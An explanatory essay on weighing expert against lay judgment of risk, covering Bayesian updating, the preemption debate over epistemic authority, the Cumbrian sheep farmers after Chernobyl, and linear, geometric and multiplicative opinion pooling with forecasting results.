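1 × (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 1/6, which is a probability of 1/7.

Someone who had heard only the public would put the probability at 60%. The midpoint between the experts' 10% and the public's 60% is 35%, more than twice the correct answer. Weighting the groups in proportion to their reliabilities, 90 to 60, still gives 30%. The correct figure is less than a tenth of the way from the experts' estimate to the public's.

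Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumptions | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Experts 90% reliable, public 60%, independent errors | 14% |
| Public 75% reliable | 25% |
| Public 40% reliable | 7% |
| Public only echoes the experts' sources | 10% |
| Experts 60% reliable | 50% |
| As in the first row, but starting from 5% instead of 50% | 0.9% |

If the experts' reliability falls to 60%, the groups are peers and their conflicting verdicts cancel out, leaving the reader at the starting credence, here 50%. A reader who started at 5% would return to 5%, so even a conflict between peers doesn't always justify a credence of 50%.

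The public's verdict adds nothing if it only echoes the experts' sources, for example if people have read news reports of studies that the experts have already weighed. Once you know the experts' verdict, the public's alarm is just as likely whether the additive is harmful or safe. If the public is right only 40% of the time, its verdict does provide evidence, but its alarm should make you less confident that the additive is harmful. Elga similarly says that when a friend who has often been wrong on related questions disagrees with you, you should become more confident in your own view.

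The first row also shows why the less reliable side's judgment should still count. Matheson's *Disagreement* describes two good thermometers in the same room. The slightly better one reads 80 and the other reads 74. At most one reading can be correct, and the better thermometer's is more likely to be, but the reading of 74 should still reduce your confidence in 80.

### When the judge belongs to neither group

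The reader of the additive case isn't a party to the dispute, and this changes how the arguments apply. Christensen accepts that an outsider who can assess the evidence should give it weight alongside the peers' opinions. In Kelly's case, such a person would see that the evidence supports .2, that one peer agrees and that the other doesn't, and would end up below .5. A reader without training in toxicology can't do this. For someone whose only evidence is what other people think, Kelly agrees that their opinions settle what it is reasonable to believe. His objection therefore has more force for a toxicologist than for this reader. (On a stricter view, preemption, a layperson should let the experts' judgment replace their own reasons altogether.)

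An outsider also lacks the private knowledge that sometimes justifies standing firm. If you have checked your share of the bill several times with a calculator and your friend still disagrees, you know that you aren't joking or drunk, but you can't be quite as sure about your friend. Christensen, in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, explains that such knowledge hardly helps in disputes between large groups. With ten professors on each side, a professor who stood firm for this reason would have to suppose that all ten opponents, but none of her nine allies, were joking or impaired.

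So the reader has to judge the groups by outward signs, and it matters what the reader assumes by default about their reliability. According to Christensen, we should move towards others' views only when we have positive reasons, independent of the dispute, to think them reliable. He notes that some philosophers instead require revision unless there is independent reason to downgrade the dissenters, but he thinks that view leads to scepticism. On his version, the reader can't simply grant the public its 60% in the example. Without evidence that the public is reliable, its verdict should leave the reader's credence unchanged.

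The number of people who hold an opinion is weak evidence of reliability. Christensen cites a 2012 Gallup poll in which 46% of Americans said that God created humans in roughly their present form within the last 10,000 years, and he sees no need to become less sure of evolution. Agreement among many people can be strong evidence if they judge independently. A result usually credited to Condorcet implies that if about 40 such people are each right 60% of the time, the majority view among them will be right about 90% of the time, as often as the experts in the example. Among 1,001 people, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion times. Real majorities are much less accurate because people share many of their errors, as the lay estimates of deaths from accidents and disease showed.

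Kelly describes such sharing even among the highly educated. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation almost all accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. If the students were following their teachers, their opinions added little evidence beyond their teachers' opinions. The same discount applies to the opinions of a thousand people who read the same newspaper, and to those of a panel of toxicologists who all trained in the same department.

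Evidence and incentives are better guides than numbers. Factory workers who have noticed rashes after handling the additive may know something that the panel doesn't, but people who have only seen a headline probably don't. Christensen imagines a man at a school music contest who insists that Aksel played best and turns out to be Aksel's father. We can discount his opinion without judging the performances again, because we already know that parents overrate their children. A reader can be similarly cautious about a toxicologist employed by the additive's manufacturer or a campaigner who raises money from alarm about it.

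The best sign of whether experts or the public judge risks more reliably is their record of past verdicts, counting only cases that later evidence settled independently. Treating the public's earlier alarms as false because the experts dismissed them would be bootstrapping, since it would give the experts an excellent record even if they had been wrong.

Where no such record exists, disagreement within a group is still evidence about its reliability. Christensen borrows Hilary Kornblith's argument that philosophers' failure to agree on major questions shows that their methods don't reliably lead to the truth. By the same reasoning, the toxicologists' sharp divisions over animal studies should lower a reader's estimate of their reliability on questions that depend on such studies. That doesn't make the public any more reliable. If both groups were right only half the time, neither verdict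 would be evidence either way, and the reader should keep their original credence.

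## Should lay judgment count once experts have spoken?

Experts who were right 90% of the time called an additive safe, but objections from a public that was right 60% of the time raised the probability of harm from 10% to 14%. Some philosophers think even this small adjustment is usually a mistake. On the preemption view, an authority's judgment replaces a layperson's own reasons rather than adding to them. A reader who learns that toxicologists put the risk at 1% should adopt 1%. The public's 20% would then carry no weight, since every member of the public should have adopted the 1% too.

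### Replacing reasons

Linda Zagzebski, who did most to start the current debate, adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. Drivers who accept the law's authority still know they are in a hurry, but they don't weigh that against the light when deciding whether to stop.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues that it isn't mysterious for evidence to lose its force in this way. Suppose some widgets look red to you, and a trustworthy colleague tells you that they are under a red lamp. Their appearance is no longer a reason to think they are red, and looking again won't help. Grundmann thinks an expert's judgment does the same to a layperson's reasons within the expert's field. He first worked out this version of the view with Jan Constantin. *Expert Authority and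 the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Grundmann 2026) develops it at book length and answers ten common challenges to it.

### The track-record argument

Raz's own argument was about error rates. Suppose toxicologists judge 90 of every 100 additives correctly, a reader working alone judges 60 correctly, and their errors are independent.

1. They agree about 58 additives and are both right about 54 of these.
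2. They disagree about the other 42. The toxicologists are right about 36 of these and the reader about 6.
3. A reader who always follows the toxicologists is therefore right 90 times.
4. Now suppose the reader gives the toxicologists extra weight but still overrules them in a third of the disagreements, with no special skill at choosing which. The reader will be wrong in about 12 of those 14 cases, and the total falls to 80.
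5. To match the toxicologists' record, the reader has to follow them every time.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which humans and rats predicted whether a light would flash green or red. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that always following an authority doesn't require preemption. A reader could consider every reason but give the toxicologists' verdict enough weight to always outweigh the others, and would be right just as often. She also thinks some policies would do better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when you are certain it is wrong.

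That exception helps only if lay certainty is a reliable enough sign of being right. In the example, the reader is right in only 6 of the 42 disagreements. To improve on the toxicologists' record, the reader must be right in more than half of the cases where the exception applies, and so must be over six times as likely to be certain when right as when wrong. The Monty Hall puzzle, which Grundmann cites, gives reason to doubt that this is usually so. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet studies find that about 85% of people stay with their first choice.

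A more serious limitation is that the argument covers only yes-or-no verdicts. When the answer is a probability, an independent lay opinion can improve it without overruling the experts. In the earlier example, a reader who ignores the public assigns a 10% chance of harm to each of the 50 additives that the experts call safe, and the average squared error is 0.0900. A reader who assigns 14% to the 21 that the public objects to and 7% to the other 29 reduces the error only slightly, to 0.0887. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, makes the general point that preemption usually conflicts with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

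### Has the expert already counted your evidence?

The best case for preemption therefore depends on a further assumption, which Grundmann builds his argument on, that the expert's judgment already reflects whatever the layperson knows. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein knew about everyday experience too and was much better at judging what it showed. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, her credence will differ slightly from his, and the difference will probably be a mistake.

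In the additive case, the assumption changes the estimate nearly fourfold. Suppose a reader has seen a news report of a rat study whose result is four times as likely if the additive is harmful as if it is safe. Adding this evidence to the panel's 1% gives 3.9%, which is correct if the panel hasn't read the study. If it has, the reader has counted the study twice and should have stayed at 1%.

Grundmann accepts this. He says an expert's judgment preempts lay reasons only if the layperson has no reason to think that

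- they hold relevant evidence that the expert lacks,
- the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or
- the same evidence could support several equally rational answers.

He thinks these conditions usually hold when a layperson consults an expert. Jäger is less sure, and gives the example of the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who planned a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, he chose to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet and left without explaining. Bocheński eventually obeyed, but he had no way to tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons for the original plan.

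In another case, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and doesn't see it. Constantin and Grundmann agree that the layperson may rely on this observation. They argue that the question no longer belongs to the astronomer's field, because anyone can answer it just as well by looking. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority when the comet does appear. This dispute hardly matters to someone who only wants to be accurate, since all three let the observation count.

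### Outrageous and predatory experts

In Zagzebski's example, a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. Zagzebski says you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice seems absurd only in light of what you already believe about pills, which you were supposed to have set aside. If you reject the doctor for that reason, you are still weighing the advice against your own evidence.

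Grundmann agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's answer fails. His own answer is that preemption covers only reasons that belong to the expert's field, so a layperson can still use the rest:

- **Social evidence.** You would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors wrote them, so most doctors probably disagree with yours.
- **Logic.** You can reject a biologist's theory if it contains an obvious contradiction.
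- **Other fields.** If a weather forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes, you can appeal to what you know of physics.

Outside information protects laypeople in most of his examples, but he admits that it can fail to do so in an isolated community, where they may be unable to get it. He concedes that if you can't find out what other doctors think, it could be rational to believe that you should take the pills. Lackey similarly objects that a member of a white supremacist group may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are the people to believe.

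The social evidence can even come from laypeople. Grundmann allows that if 1,000 people of modest ability do a sum independently and all get the same answer, they outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. The public's answers in risk surveys are rarely that independent or unanimous.

Some experts know the truth and abuse people's trust in them. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises this as a new objection to preemption. Jäger gives the example of Larry Nassar, the national medical coordinator for USA Gymnastics, who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. A patient who had set aside her own reasons would find it harder to recognise that what a doctor called treatment was abuse. Hexsel replies that a suitably limited form of preemption doesn't leave people defenceless against such experts. That seems right if the limits allow a patient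 to use her own experience as evidence about the doctor's motives, which medical training gives him no special authority to judge. In risk disputes, the closest parallel is an expert with a financial reason to mislead, as when the lead and tobacco industries influenced research into their own products.

Lackey instead treats experts as advisers, whose testimony is always one piece of evidence among others. Her model is the jury, which hears experts from both sides and then reaches its own verdict. Advisers should also explain their reasons and answer questions. This helps a reader find out whether the toxicologists have seen a particular study, but it is less useful as a test of accuracy, because someone can explain a false view clearly.

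The two sides disagree less about the additive than they seem to. A reader who treats the panel as an adviser should still end up very close to 1% if the panel has seen all the evidence, and a reader who accepts Grundmann's conditions may use any evidence the panel has missed.

### Choosing between rival experts

None of this helps much when experts disagree with each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, describes five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts.

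A novice usually can't check technical claims, but can see whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman takes this as a modest sign that the first expert knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs, since debaters and witnesses can learn them.

**How many other experts agree.** This helps only if the others would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If *X* and *Y* are two people who accept a claim, the strength of their joint support is

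[P(*X* accepts it | true) / P(*X* accepts it | false)] × [P(*Y* accepts it | *X* does, true) / P(*Y* accepts it | *X* does, false)].

Suppose *X* is right 90% of the time, so the first ratio is 9. If *Y* is an equally reliable toxicologist who judges independently, the second ratio is also 9, and the two judgments together multiply the odds by 81. If *Y* instead copies *X* 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the second ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and neither *Y* nor a thousand more people like *Y* would change the odds.

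Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could provide evidence in at least one way. If they chose their leader carefully, after comparing several candidates, their choice suggests that the leader is reliable. But the novice then needs to know how they chose.

Degrees, professional accreditation and experience show that established experts in the field judged someone competent. This evidence is less useful if the whole field shares a bias.

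**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profits. A novice can often find out who paid for a study without understanding its methods.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all, because anyone may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. Few people can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Novices can therefore check old predictions without becoming experts. They can then extend some trust to the people whom successful predictors trained or recommend.

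Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks these criteria fail where people need them most. In disputes over climate change, both sides have skilled debaters and people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of chasing money or prestige. Those who reject the consensus call it groupthink. Judging that accusation takes expertise, because all science involves a great deal of legitimate trust, and a novice doesn't know how much scientists in the field ought to rely on one another. Track records help little more, since the two sides often dispute what happened. Where the record is clear, Levy adds, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

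According to Levy, we can use Goldman's criteria to extend our trust from sources we already trust to new ones, but not to correct trust that was misplaced from the start. Watson (2025) also concludes in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

Levy's argument is strong when a novice has to choose between two well-credentialed opponents. The reader of the additive case has the easier task of comparing a whole panel of toxicologists with a sample of the public. The reader needs to know only whether toxicologists as a group have judged such risks better than the public has. Levy accepts that a bad record across a whole field would be a clear reason to distrust it.

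### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Preemption fails when laypeople have evidence that the experts haven't considered. The best-known example is from the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the grazing land there, and the government banned farmers from selling the contaminated sheep. According to Waldman's *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, the physicists whom officials consulted said the land would be safe again within three weeks, but the farmers expected it to take years.

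The physicists were badly wrong. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book on such cases, attributes the error to a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soils. Clay binds caesium tightly, but in upland peat it stays available to plants. Nuclear Monitor, an anti-nuclear newsletter, explains that the sheep ate contaminated grass and recycled the caesium. Restrictions lasted until 2000 in Northern Ireland and for almost 25 years in Scotland. The Food Standards Agency allowed the last restricted farms in England and Wales to move sheep without monitoring from 1 June 2012.

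The scientists also made the mistake of ignoring the farmers' advice about a field experiment. They planned to confine sheep to test plots, and the farmers told them that penned sheep would be nothing like sheep roaming the open hills. Nisbet, in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, calls the government's early response flawed and bureaucratic because it ignored what the farmers knew. Over many years, farmers, local officials and independent scientists learned to work together.

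The farmers' two claims deserve different amounts of credit. They knew from daily work how hill sheep live, so their objection to the pens was a kind of evidence the scientists lacked. Their prediction of years was closer to the truth than the physicists' three weeks, but working with sheep doesn't teach anyone how long caesium stays in peat. The prediction may have come more from distrust of official reassurance. Trust is the main subject of the original study, by the sociologist Brian Wynne. His *Misunderstood misunderstanding* argues that whether people believe scientific advice depends on their relationship with the institutions that give it. A local representative of the National Farmers' Union, quoted in the chapter *The science of the lambs*, put it more sharply: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

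Splitting the difference would have made poor use of the farmers' knowledge. If an official had averaged the physicists' three weeks with, say, a farmer's guess of ten years, the official would have expected the restrictions to last about five years but left the faulty model and the useless experiment uncorrected. The official would have done better to tell the scientists what was wrong with the pens and have them measure caesium in the local soil.

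Cumbrian farmers had a similar experience during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. In an interview for *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*, a local person with links to farming described officials searching by helicopter for half a million missing sheep. They were searching in May, during lambing, but using figures from a June two years earlier, when there would have been far more sheep on the land. The officials wouldn't listen. When the army arrived, it asked for someone who knew the farms.

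### Experience and general worry

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have used the Cumbrian case to argue that people can become experts through experience, without formal qualifications. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to work in a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with people who work in it. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming, though none in nuclear physics. On this account, they were specialists the scientists had failed to recognise. The case therefore doesn't show that the judgment of the public in general should get more weight, since someone in London who was frightened of radiation had no comparable knowledge.

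Collins and Evans also distinguish expertise from the political right to take part in a decision, which people can have without special knowledge. Wynne (2008) says that Collins and Evans, among others, have misread his work. He distinguishes questions about who has knowledge from questions about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. Such concerns are relevant to what governments should do, but not to how likely an additive is to cause harm.

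Asking people what they have seen can often distinguish local knowledge from general worry. "Penned sheep don't graze like sheep on the hill" is a specific claim from experience that a scientist can check. "They always tell us it's safe" might be a fair comment on past officials, but it adds no information about caesium. Local knowledge can also be reassuring, as it was when the missing sheep turned out to be a counting mistake.

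A survey of the public is a bad way to find such knowledge. Suppose 1% of respondents work in the factory that makes the additive and put the risk at 60% because of what they have seen there. If everyone else's average estimate is 19.6%, the overall mean is 20%, so the workers' experience raises the mean by only 0.4 percentage points. The median would probably not change. If someone interviewed the workers instead and passed on what they had seen, the toxicologists could investigate it and revise their own estimate of 1%.

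## Which average of two probabilities is sound?

Someone who gives two estimates equal weight still has to choose how to average them. The choice makes no difference for 40% and 60%, because every common rule gives 50%, but it matters a great deal when one estimate is very small. Suppose toxicologists put the chance that a second additive causes serious harm at 0.1%, and the public puts it at 10%. Three standard rules give answers ranging from about 0.01% to about 5%.

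### Three rules and one pair of numbers

Linear pooling is the weighted average already used for the first additive. For any two probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, with weight *w* on *p*₁, it gives

*p* = *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂.

With equal weights, 0.1% and 10% give 5.05%.

The other rules are easier to state in odds, written *o*. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and 10% is 1 to 9. Geometric pooling takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds:

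*o* = (*o*₁)^*w* × (*o*₂)^(1 − *w*).

With equal weights, this is the square root of 1/999 × 1/9, which gives odds of about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%.

Multiplicative pooling multiplies the odds without taking a root:

*o* = *o*₁ × *o*₂.

The result is 1 to 8,991, or 0.011%, which is nine times lower than even the toxicologists' estimate.

The linear result depends almost entirely on the larger number. If the toxicologists lowered their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the midpoint would fall only from 5.05% to 5.00%, while the geometric result would fall from 1.04% to 0.11%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity in favour of geometric pooling, because an expert who gives a very low probability may have good grounds for it. But the same sensitivity gives great influence to anyone who carelessly gives a tiny number. A single answer of exactly 0, which a few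 forecasters gave in the tournament on existential risk, would pull the geometric mean to 0 unless someone else had answered 100%.

### Multiplying assumes a starting point

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call the multiplicative rule "upco" in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. It treats each probability as a report of separate evidence, which supports the claim if the probability is above 50% and counts against it if the probability is below 50%. The public's 10% therefore counts as strong evidence that the additive is safe, which is why the combined figure is lower than both estimates.

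That is a strange way to read the public's answer. Few additives cause serious harm, so someone who says 10% is probably alarmed. Suppose both groups began by knowing that 1% of such additives are harmful, which is odds of 1 to 99. The toxicologists' evidence then reduced the odds by a factor of about 10.1, to 1 to 999, and the public's raised them by a factor of 11, to 1 to 9. Applying both changes to the starting odds gives

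1/99 × 1/10.1 × 11 ≈ 1/91,

or a probability of about 1.1%. You get the same answer by multiplying the two groups' odds and dividing once by the starting odds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that upco without this correction counts the starting point twice, unless it is 50%.

The corrected answer is close to the geometric mean only because 1% happens to lie about halfway between 0.1% and 10% on the odds scale. Other starting points give very different results:

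| Shared starting point | Combined probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 53% |

If both groups started at 10%, the public has learned nothing, and the combined probability is the toxicologists' figure. If both started at 0.01%, each has found separate evidence of harm, and together their evidence makes harm more likely than not. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy. It is reasonable when the evidence really is separate, but the table shows how much the rule depends on a base rate. For a danger with no precedent, people may disagree about the base rate as much as about the risk.

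### Fair representation or good evidence

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish fairness, a procedural aim, from accuracy, an epistemic one. They conclude that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds but not epistemic ones, even when more competent members get more weight.

The procedural case for linear pooling rests on a theorem that it is the only rule that meets two conditions when there are more than two possible states of the world. First, the group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Second, if the members agree on every probability, the group must adopt those probabilities. Dietrich and List see the first condition as democratic. It also stops whoever sets the agenda from changing the group's answer to one question by adding another.

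Dietrich and List think that when a panel wants its probability to reflect the evidence, the right rule depends on how much information its members share. Suppose every member of a climate panel gives a claim a probability of 90%. If they have all discussed the same information, the panel should also say 90%, which is what geometric pooling gives. But if each member started much lower and reached 90% through different private evidence, the panel knows more than any one member and should go above 90%. Multiplicative pooling, with the shared starting point divided out, gives this result. Dietrich and List add that neither rule is right when members share only some of their information.

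Experts and laypeople often fit neither case, because the layperson knows only part of what the experts know. Easwaran and colleagues agree with defenders of preemption that a layperson in this position should adopt the toxicologists' estimate rather than average it with their own.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give linear pooling more credit for accuracy. In their example, three people guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it actually weighs 91. The average of their squared errors is 31.3, but the squared error of their mean guess is 21.8. Whenever people's estimates differ, the arithmetic mean has a smaller squared error than the estimates have on average, and no other rule guarantees this. This wisdom-of-crowds result doesn't help much when the reader already knows which estimate came from the toxicologists.

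### When the arithmetic mean is right

Dietrich and List's verdict has exceptions, because the arithmetic mean is exactly right for some kinds of number. One is a set of probabilities from rival models. Suppose a chemical harms rats through a mechanism that may or may not operate in humans. If it doesn't, the chance of serious harm is 0.1%, and if it does, the chance is 10%. The overall probability is then

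P(harm) = P(no mechanism) × 0.1% + P(mechanism) × 10%.

If the two possibilities are equally likely, the answer is 5.05%, and the geometric mean is too low by a factor of five. If the mechanism has only a 1 in 100 chance of operating in humans, the answer is 0.2%. The weights are the probabilities that each model is correct, so fairness has no bearing on them.

The online post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default but makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. One commenter objected that people's overall judgments are models too, so the distinction is unclear. The author tentatively replied that what matters is how much people's information differs.

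A member of the public who says 10% is rarely reporting what a particular model implies, so this argument doesn't usually support averaging that figure with the experts'. It can apply when the reader distrusts the experts. If there is a 5% chance that the manufacturer has bribed the panel, and the reader would put the risk at 10% in that case, the overall probability is about 0.6%.

The arithmetic mean also works for some frequencies. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that if two people have watched separate, equally large sets of tosses of the same coin, the average of their probabilities for the next toss comes close to what all the tosses together would support. Similarly, if one clinic has seen a reaction in 1 of 1,000 patients and another in 100 of 1,000, the combined rate is 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%, which is the mean of the two clinics' rates. But a gap that large may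 mean the clinics were treating different kinds of patients.

### The order of learning

Another defect of linear pooling with fixed weights is that the result can depend on when you average. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, compares this to a shop that takes both $5 and 20% off a $100 tree. The price is $76 if the $5 comes off first and $75 if the 20% does.

In Wilson's main example, two peers know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One is 80% confident that it is biased and the other is 20% confident. If they average first, both move to 50%, and after seeing the coin land heads they should be 66.7% confident. If they see the toss first, their separate credences rise to 88.9% and 33.3%, which average to 61.1%, even though the evidence is the same. Wilson adds that if they learn of the toss and the disagreement at the same moment, the view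 gives no definite answer.

The order of averaging and updating also matters for the additive. Suppose a new test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the additive is harmful as if it is harmless. Averaging 0.1% and 10% before updating on the result gives a final probability of 34.7%, while averaging after updating gives 26.8%. Geometric pooling gives 9.5% either way.

Elkin and Pettigrew develop a defence of linear pooling suggested by the work of the statistician Howard Raiffa. The weights should change with new evidence, because whoever gave that evidence a higher probability has earned more trust. In Wilson's example, the peer who suspected a bias gave heads a probability of 90%, and the other gave it 60%. If their weights change in that proportion, from 50–50 to 60–40, averaging after the toss also gives 66.7%.

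This reweighting seems right when the evidence tests the skill in question, but is less convincing when the evidence is irrelevant to that skill. In the earlier example, it favours the public for having expected a foreign manufacturer, though that doesn't make the public better at toxicology.

Splitting the difference also makes the result depend on the order in which someone hears several opinions. Suppose a reader starts at 1% and splits the difference with each group in turn. The reader ends at 5.3% after hearing the toxicologists first and the public second, but at 2.8% in the reverse order, because the last group heard gets half the weight. Splitting the difference geometrically has the same problem.

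Under upco, the order makes no difference. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, prove a stronger result about someone who reads two columnists on two different elections. After each column, the person combines their own probability with the columnist's and then adjusts related beliefs, such as who will win a majority. Upco is the only rule that always leads to the same final beliefs in either order, provided that the rule meets four conditions:

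- if one side says 50%, the result rises with the other side's probability;
- if both sides say 50%, the result is 50%;
- small changes in a probability don't cause sudden jumps in the result;
- swapping the two people's probabilities makes no difference.

On this view, someone at 40% who reads a columnist at 80% should move to about 73%, not 60%.

The condition about swapping limits how far the theorem applies to experts and the public. It suits two people who are equally competent and well informed, and Pettigrew and Weisberg say that upco may not be appropriate otherwise. They also warn in *Geometric Pooling* that if you combine your view with the same person's more than once by multiplying, you count their old evidence again each time. If you toss a coin and get heads and then tails, while a colleague gets two tails, pooling by multiplying after each round leaves you as confident as if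 you had seen two heads in six tosses, when there was really one in four. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion right but treats the evidence as half as strong as it is. People hear the same opinions about a health scare many times, so double counting would be hard to avoid.

### Why you can't fully trust two experts

Averaging also conflicts with how people normally rely on experts. In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow imagines two weather forecasters, Al and Bert. You might want to adopt either one's forecast if you heard only his, and take a weighted average if you heard both. You would also want to allow that they might disagree. Gallow proves that no coherent set of probabilities can meet all these conditions if the weights are fixed and neither is zero.

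A simple case shows why. Suppose you know that each of them will say that the chance of rain is either 1/3 or 2/3.

1. Take all the days when Al says 1/3. You trust Al, so you expect rain on a third of them.
2. On some of those days Bert also says 1/3. Their average is 1/3, so you expect rain on a third of those days as well.
3. You must therefore expect rain on a third of the remaining days, when Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3.
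4. Now take all the days when Bert says 2/3. By the same reasoning, you must expect rain on two thirds of the days when Bert says 2/3 and Al says 1/3.
5. Steps 3 and 4 are about the same days, so you contradict yourself unless you are certain that such days never happen.

Adjusting the weights doesn't help here, because the argument uses averaging only when the forecasters agree. Gallow suggests that you can either stop deferring to each forecaster alone or rank them and follow Al whenever they differ. In his numerical example of the first option, you would go to 50% when they disagree, but if you heard only Al's 1/3 you would go to 5/12, since Bert's forecast might be higher. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, Snow Zhang has shown that many other pooling rules have the same problem, so giving up the arithmetic mean may not be enough.

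Many readers would adopt the toxicologists' estimate of 0.1% if they heard nothing else. They can also predict that the public's figure will be higher, since the public is usually more alarmed about chemicals than toxicologists are. Readers who plan to raise their estimate every time they hear the public's figure should have started above 0.1%. I think the public's figure is therefore a reason to raise an estimate only if it is higher than usual for an additive that toxicologists rate this way. If it is lower than usual, it should be reassuring.

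Easwaran and colleagues handle a similar case by moving the break-even point. If a basketball fan is too optimistic about her team, you might raise your own probability of a win only when hers is above 60%. Suppose the public typically says 5% when toxicologists say 0.1%. The public's 10% for this additive then roughly doubles the odds of harm, and the reader moves from 0.1% to 0.21%. If the public typically says 20%, its 10% lowers the odds, and the reader moves to 0.04%. Both results are far below the midpoint of 0.1% and 10%.

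### Extremizing

When separate evidence points the same way, an average is too cautious. Suppose two analysts start at 50% and each finds different evidence that takes them to 80%. The arithmetic and geometric means are both 80%, but the combined evidence supports 94%. Forecasting researchers correct for this by extremizing, which usually means pushing an average further from 50%. A common method multiplies the average of the forecasters' log-odds (the logarithms of their odds) by a factor γ:

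log *o* = γ × (log *o*₁ + log *o*₂) / 2.

With two forecasters, γ = 1 gives geometric pooling and γ = 2 gives upco. Tammet and colleagues show that geometric pooling is correct when both forecasters are repeating the same evidence, and that upco is correct when their evidence is independent and they both started from 50%.

Results from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, fit this explanation. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), extremizing generally improved the project's averaged forecasts. Forecasts from teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing, probably because they already reflected most of the available information. The more expertise forecasters claimed, the less extremizing their forecasts seemed to need. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*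 (2015) adds that extremizing matters more as forecasters' information grows and becomes more varied.

For small probabilities, the result of extremizing depends on which point the average is moved away from. With γ = 1.5, moving the geometric mean of 1.04% away from 50% lowers it to 0.11%, while moving it away from a 1% base rate raises it slightly, to 1.07%. The base rate is the better choice if the forecasters know it, for the same reason that it belongs in multiplicative pooling. There isn't much to extremize in the additive case anyway, because the two groups' estimates lie on opposite sides of the base rate, so one group's evidence raises the probability and the other's lowers it.

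### How the rules have performed

Tests on people's forecasts have mostly favoured the geometric mean of odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that geometric pooling typically beats linear pooling on real-world data, citing a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* cites two large evaluations in which the geometric mean of odds did better than both the arithmetic mean and the median.

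An averaging rule can also score well because its bias offsets the forecasters' bias. On data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the geometric mean of the probabilities at first did even better than the geometric mean of odds. The post attributes this to forecasters there expecting "yes" too often, which this average offset by leaning towards "no". When the author swapped "yes" and "no" in 860 resolved questions, it performed much worse. In a later test it no longer had an advantage, and the author withdrew the recommendation.

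Results for AI forecasters are more mixed. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined pairs of weaker language models, with weights learned from data, and compared their Brier scores (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome) with a benchmark for each group of models. The best linear pair beat the benchmark in 11 groups and the best log-odds pair in 8. In four groups only the linear pair beat it, and in one only the log-odds pair did. The researchers picked the best pairs using the test results, which overstates the performance of both methods. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) ran an AI forecaster five times on each question and preferred to average the log-odds because that worked better in practice. Only the arithmetic mean came with a proof that it would score at least as well as the average single run.

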